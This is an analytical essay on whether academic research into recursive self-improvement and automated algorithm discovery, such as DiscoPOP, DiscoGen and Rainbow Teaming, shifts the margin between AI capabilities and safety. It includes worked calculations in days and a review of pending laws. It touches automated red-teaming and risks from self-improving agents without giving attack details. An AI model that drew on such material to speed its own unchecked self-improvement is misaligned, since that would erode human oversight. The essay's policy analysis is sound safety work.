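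1. Superintelligent AI could cure diseases, create abundance and help to protect the environment, and these benefits are likely to outweigh the risks.
2. Humanity will inevitably make self-improving AI.
3. Open-ended search and self-improvement can also help researchers to find and fix dangerous behaviour.
4. People who care about safety should therefore help to build it and try to make it go well.

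The behaviour of large companies supports the second reason. In Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after training. Axios calls this recursive self-improvement, but it uses the term loosely, since a model can learn from experience without getting better at designing AI. Weston and Foerster say that frontier developers are clearly aiming for self-improving AI despite knowing its long-term risks.

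Anthropic, which is itself pursuing recursive self-improvement, wrote in 2026 that the technology "is not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for, according to the technology site Stuff. Limited computing power, poor judgement or government action could each delay it for a long time.

Even if self-improving AI is coming anyway, this argument justifies too much, because anyone who believes they are careful can use it. Suppose 12 groups each bring the technology forward by one month. Each can say that it is coming anyway and that their own contribution is small, but if the contributions add up, together they bring it forward by a year. Believing that the technology is coming anyway can also help make it true, since researchers who expect others to build it are more willing to build it themselves.

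Clune could answer that if everyone who worried about safety left the field, less careful people would make the important decisions. This is his best argument, but it depends on the careful researchers doing something different. He says that Recursive will put safety first and expand its safety work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. He doesn't say what result would make the company slow down or stop, so outsiders can't tell whether it is keeping the promise.

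Even if self-improving AI is inevitable, a company can also affect when it arrives. Suppose it would arrive in January 2032 without a certain company and in January 2031 with it. If the necessary safety methods will be ready in July 2031 in both cases, the company turns a six-month safety margin into a six-month shortfall. The company would improve on the original margin only if its safety work brought those methods forward by more than a year. A person can therefore accept that the technology is certain to arrive and still object to the company for speeding it up.

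According to BusinessCloud, Recursive promised to prioritise safety and said that its approach "will likely be the fastest path to superintelligence". If that forecast is right, the company could affect when superintelligence arrives much more than an ordinary university group could.

Some people at the frontier say that the industry is moving too fast. Turing Post reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. An AI-generated news summary, OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026), also lists the UN among those urging developers to slow down. OpenAI's short pause in some of its training shows that a leading company can delay work when it chooses to. This doesn't prove that the whole industry could slow down together, but it suggests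 that companies have some control over the pace.

Clune's first two reasons also weaken each other. If self-improving AI is inevitable, its benefits will arrive without him, so he can take credit only for making them come earlier or turn out better. Earlier benefits matter, because people die every year of diseases that such AI might cure, but going faster also leaves less time to make the system safe. The benefits therefore justify going faster only if the lives saved outweigh the added risk, and Clune does not compare the two in his essay.

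His argument about safety is better supported. He cites Rainbow Teaming and methods in which AI looks for surprising abilities and faults in other models. But building Rainbow Teaming didn't require a self-improving system, and the model that wrote its prompts stayed the same throughout the search. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers didn't rebuild themselves either. These results are a good reason to develop open-ended search as a safety tool, but a much weaker reason to make the searcher improve itself.

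Other academics reject the work more firmly. David Krueger, of the University of Montreal and the Mila research institute, worked on the interview study with Field and Douglas. He criticised a 2026 ICLR workshop on recursive self-improvement, whose organisers expected more than 500 people. In an article by the magazine Foom, excerpted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he called the research "unconscionable". He complained that the field treated it like an obscure mathematical problem and ignored its effects on society. He was talking about the whole field and, like Mowshowitz, did not single out the Oxford lab.

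Mingchen Zhuge of King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, the workshop's main contact, accepted part of the criticism. The organisers had written little about safety in the proposal and on the website, and he agreed that they could make it more prominent. But he told Foom that recursive self-improvement was at an early stage, and that the organisers wanted to encourage many different methods and would also welcome research on its safety.

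Foom points out that most of the older warnings about self-improvement have not been updated for the way people build AI today, and that the methods now called self-improvement vary widely. Krueger's objection therefore applies more strongly to some projects than to others. An agent that adjusts a loss function for a small image classifier is far from an intelligence explosion, but the self-rebuilding agents that Goldie and colleagues propose are closer to what the older warnings described.

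Zhuge's point about timing can also support the opposite conclusion. If the field is still young, researchers can add safety work before the methods become powerful and widely used, when doing so is easier. Weston and Foerster likewise write that work on finding flaws in AI systems should be under way now, because it will be too late once the systems are in full use.

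## How to compare the two effects

The researchers' arguments don't show how much any one result changes the safety margin. To determine that, we need to measure capability and safety effects in the same unit, and here we use days.

### Differential technological development

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for differential technological development. This means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. The aim is to change the order in which technologies arrive, whatever happens to the overall pace.

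Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea into advice for research funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. Their precedent, in the working-paper version, is the preference for low-emission technologies, which can replace more harmful ones. They think the same approach could reduce risks from synthetic biology and AI. It requires foreseeing what a technology will do and influencing when it arrives, and they conclude that both are sometimes possible.

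The results of algorithm discovery are hard to foresee, because the same search can produce a safety method or a cheaper way to train any model. So the principle is easier to apply to individual results than to the whole field.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) advise researchers to judge safety work by its effect on the balance between safety and general capabilities, such as reasoning and accuracy on ordinary tasks. If a method makes a model safer but also more capable, they call the added capability a "capabilities externality". How this added capability affects overall safety is unclear, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage.

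Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how much a method improves a safety score and how much it changes a score that reflects general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet. Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model has to identify inputs unlike anything it saw in training. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this. Suppose each extra point of accuracy usually brings half a point of anomaly detection. A method that adds two points of accuracy and one of detection has improved detection only as much as the accuracy gain would predict, whereas one that adds a point of detection at the same accuracy has improved safety relative to general ability.

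DiscoPOP does poorly on this test. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that training on people's preferences over general tasks can make a model more capable, because users prefer smarter models. DiscoPOP's search scored models on the quality of their conversation, which is a general preference of this kind.

However, two benchmark scores can't show whether a result changes the safety margin. A method that improves safety much more than capabilities has no effect if developers ignore it, or if another group was about to publish the same thing.

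### Calculating the change in the margin

An estimate in days needs three inputs for each side of the comparison:

- G, the size of the gain: how many days sooner the capability or the safety method would arrive if developers used the result and nobody else supplied it
- p, the chance that developers adopt the result
- u, the share of the gain that others would not have supplied in time

Multiplying them gives the expected advance, which is an average over the possible outcomes. The expected change in the safety margin is then

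(G × p × u for the safety method) − (G × p × u for the dangerous capability)

For a level gain in efficiency, u is the chance that nobody else would have found the same improvement before the dangerous capability arrived. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a similar idea, neglectedness, when they advise researchers on choosing problems. They consider general capabilities "obviously not neglected", which suggests that u is usually low for capability research. BOLD may be an exception because it looks for training methods that companies are not pursuing.

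For example, a group might publish a training method and a safety method. The training method makes AI 1% more efficient, which brings later systems forward by 3.3 days if efficiency triples every year. The safety method is worth 30 days and has a 5% chance of adoption, and nobody else would have developed either method. The inputs in that last sentence are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works.

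| Assumed chance that developers adopt the training method | Capability arrives sooner by | Safety method arrives sooner by | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 days | 1.5 days | +0.84 days |
| 45% | 1.5 days | 1.5 days | about 0 |
| 60% | 1.98 days | 1.5 days | −0.48 days |

The same two papers help safety in the first row and harm it in the last only because the rows assume different values for a probability that nobody has measured. The result also depends on how likely companies were to find the training method in time anyway. If that chance were 50%, the harm in the last row would fall to 0.99 days and the margin would grow by 0.51 days.

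The 30 days are easy to overstate, because the margin depends on the last safety method to arrive. An unlearning method that arrived a month earlier would add nothing to the margin if scalable oversight were still a year away, though it might prevent other harm in the meantime.

### Why a rate gain needs a different sum

The calculation assumes that each result is worth a fixed number of days, but a result that raises the rate of progress keeps saving time. A tool that sped up all capability progress by 1% would bring the dangerous capability forward by about 3.6 days for every year that remained before it arrived. With a 20% chance of adoption, the expected speedup would be 0.72 days per year. If the capability were one year away, the safety method in the example, worth 1.5 days, would outweigh this. If it were ten years away, the expected speedup would be 7.2 days, which would outweigh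 the safety method.

The tool might also speed up safety research. Let T be the number of days until the safety method or the capability would arrive without the tool, and let g be the fraction by which the tool speeds up work on it. For small values of g,

change in margin ≈ (g × T for the safety method) − (g × T for the capability)

Suppose the capability is six years away and the safety method five and a half, so the safety method arrives with a margin of about 183 days. A tool that sped up only capability research by 1% would cut the margin to about 161 days. If it also sped up safety research by 0.5%, the margin would be 171 days. If it sped up both by 1%, both would arrive proportionally sooner and the margin would be 181 days.

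A tool that helps both kinds of research equally is much less harmful than one that helps capability research more. Equal help may be hard to achieve, since discovery agents need clear scores and capability research has more of them. Some preparations for dangerous AI, such as passing a law or training inspectors, might not get faster at all.

### Three results with Oxford authors

DiscoPOP is a loss function, DiscoGen is an open suite of discovery tasks, and Rainbow Teaming is an automated red-teaming method. Researchers measured how well each one works, but most of the inputs to a calculation comparing the effects on capabilities and safety are guesses.

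| Result | What is known | What is a guess |
|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | Small gains on one test of conversation and slightly worse results on summaries; available in a popular training tool | Value in days; use by frontier developers; effect on refusing harmful requests |
| DiscoGen | Agents score below the human-written baseline; tuning their instructions on more tasks helps | Whether companies will train on it; how much that would speed up research; how soon they would build their own version |
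| Rainbow Teaming | Far fewer attacks succeed after training, with little change in general ability | Value in days; how much Meta would have done without the universities |

DiscoPOP's effect on capabilities is probably tiny. Even if it made all AI training 1% more efficient, which would be generous for a loss function used in one late stage, it would bring capabilities forward by only about two hours, given a 5% chance of adoption and a 50% share. Its effect on safety could be zero, positive or negative.

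DiscoGen's effect is much harder to estimate because training on it could increase the pace of AI progress. Assuming the same adoption chance and share, a 1% increase would move progress forward by about 0.09 days a year, and a 10% increase by about 0.8 days. No evidence supports either percentage, and the effect could also be zero.

Companies hold most of the figures that would help. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of frontier developers' research is automated, how much computing power AI-directed experiments use, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to improvements in models. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell how much a better discovery agent would be worth to a company.

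DiscoGen's benefit to safety depends on how people use it, since an agent that improves at designing optimisers will not necessarily improve at unlearning. Goldie and colleagues suggest using DiscoGen to find out whether agents are biased towards particular fields or parts of an algorithm. If DiscoGen had more safety fields, researchers could use it to compare how much a new agent helps safety research with how much it helps capability research, which would be direct evidence on the two values of g.

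Rainbow Teaming does best on Hendrycks and Mazeika's two measurements, since training on its prompts made a model much harder to attack and barely changed the model's general ability. It is also more likely to be adopted than most academic work, because most of its authors were at Meta. But for the same reason, Meta might have produced the method without Oxford or UCL. If the method were worth 30 days and had a 50% chance of adoption, and the universities supplied a tenth of the gain, their contribution would be 1.5 days. Their contribution would be zero if a different safety method were the last to arrive.

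### When safety and capabilities are hard to separate

Some researchers argue that they must advance capabilities to study the dangers of capable AI. Hendrycks and Mazeika disagree. They say safety researchers can work on the many neglected safety problems that exist now, and study stronger models once others build them.

Their answer is stronger today than it was in 2022, at least for language models. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers ran on an existing model that a university group can also pay to use. The answer is weaker where companies restrict access, as Kirgis and colleagues found when they could not use Claude Fable 5 for their tests. It also doesn't cover systems that nobody has built. For example, researchers can't learn how an agent that rebuilds its own scaffold goes wrong until somebody makes one.

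However, a university could build a small agent of this kind in a sealed environment and publish its failures without releasing the agent itself. Companies might still learn something from the paper, but they would be less likely to adopt the design than if they could download the agent. This supports careful experiments on self-improving agents, but is a poor argument for releasing better ones.

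A better understanding of how AI learns can also improve both capabilities and safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from data that people have not labelled. It can make models more accurate, more robust and easier to monitor. An AI system that plans further ahead can achieve harder goals, but may also be more careful about actions it can't undo.

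Such a result counts toward both effects. If it is worth ten days to each, with the same chance of adoption and the same share, the margin doesn't change. But if companies have a 60% chance of using it for capabilities and a 30% chance of using it for safety, the margin shrinks by three days. Researchers can sometimes avoid advancing both by choosing a narrower goal. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (being only as confident as the evidence allows) and honesty. Greater accuracy makes a model generally more capable, so they recommend that safety researchers work on calibration and honesty.

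Safety methods can also affect when a company releases a model. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that safety work creates a false sense of security, which leads companies to deploy models earlier. If a developer released a model with other serious faults because it had done well in red-teaming, the safety method would have made the danger arrive sooner. The calculation omits this effect because it treats the two advances as independent.

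### Whether laws and the industry letter reach universities

The main American state laws on frontier AI have little effect on academic discovery research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's SB 53 has no such exemption, but both laws define a frontier model by the same amount of computing power.

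That amount is more than 10²⁶ calculations. BOLD's starting allocation on Isambard would take almost 14 years at full speed to reach it. The 5,000 H100s that BOLD hopes for would take about eight months. Even then, the laws would apply to the model, not to the algorithm used to train it. DiscoPOP and DiscoGen are not models, so a lab could publish something that made every frontier model cheaper to train without coming under either law.

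*'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American congressman Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. The bill's effect on universities would depend on how it defined self-improvement. The definition might cover only systems that design their own successors, or it might also include an agent whose instructions another model rewrites, as in the DiscoGen experiment.

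Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a separate bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the bill's penalties could apply to "unaffiliated individuals" as well as company decision-makers. The bill is still in committee. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation had largely stalled by 30 November, though that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

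British law matters more to BOLD. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a UK bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. The conditions of UKRI's grant are a more immediate constraint on the lab. They require attention to security and ethics where appropriate, which is much less specific than a duty to estimate the effect on AI progress.

The industry's proposals focus on companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The statement does not mention universities, but some signatories have links to academic research. Dawn Song, a professor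 at Berkeley, signed as a vice-president at Meta, and Edward Hughes, who had compared open-ended AI to raising a child, signed as chief scientist of the company Inherent.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more detailed proposal in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that companies would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Critics quoted there say the plan would not stop the most dangerous advances, and Casar wants a ban instead.

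Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait internally. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), staff may still use a new model for security and safety research during the wait if the company has confirmed that the model is safe for internal use. Giving safety researchers the tool first is differential technological development within one company. The wait could add up to 14 days to the margin with each generation of models, far more than either paper in the worked example. The gain would be smaller if capability researchers used the wait well, for instance by working with the previous model.

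A successful slowdown in industry would make the gap in these rules more important. Suppose companies would normally find an optimiser two months after a university did, but would need eight months under a speed limit. The university's discovery would then give capabilities a lead for eight months instead of two, so the share u would rise even if the university changed nothing.

### What a university group can decide

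There are few outside rules, so much depends on the research group's own decisions, beginning with which scores its systems optimize. The group could add safety fields to DiscoGen or rerun DiscoPOP's search with a safety score. To shift the balance toward safety, it would also have to check for gains in general ability, which Anthropic's experiment did not screen out.

There is some reason to do this before discovery agents become much stronger. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense that about 75% of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. The report was about aircraft, so the figure is only a loose guide to software, but a task suite is easier to change before many people depend on it.

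A group also decides what to release and when. In the worked example, withholding the training code might reduce the chance of adoption from 60% to 20%, which would save 1.32 days. Withholding the safety method would defeat its purpose. A reasonable policy would be to publish safety tests and defences immediately, and to reserve managed openness for tools that could train stronger discovery agents. Methods that help small models as much as large ones are better candidates for quick release than methods that mainly help frontier developers.

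Finally, the group can measure more of the inputs. It could test each method at several model sizes, report safety and general ability together, and ask companies whether they use the result. A discovery lab could also adapt the X-Risk Sheet, a worksheet Hendrycks and Mazeika designed to help researchers analyse the risks of their safety papers. The lab could record its estimates of G, p and u before each release and, two years later, compare them with what happened. Sandbrink and colleagues intended their principle to inform public research funding, so UKRI could ask BOLD for these estimates when deciding whether to release the rest of the grant.
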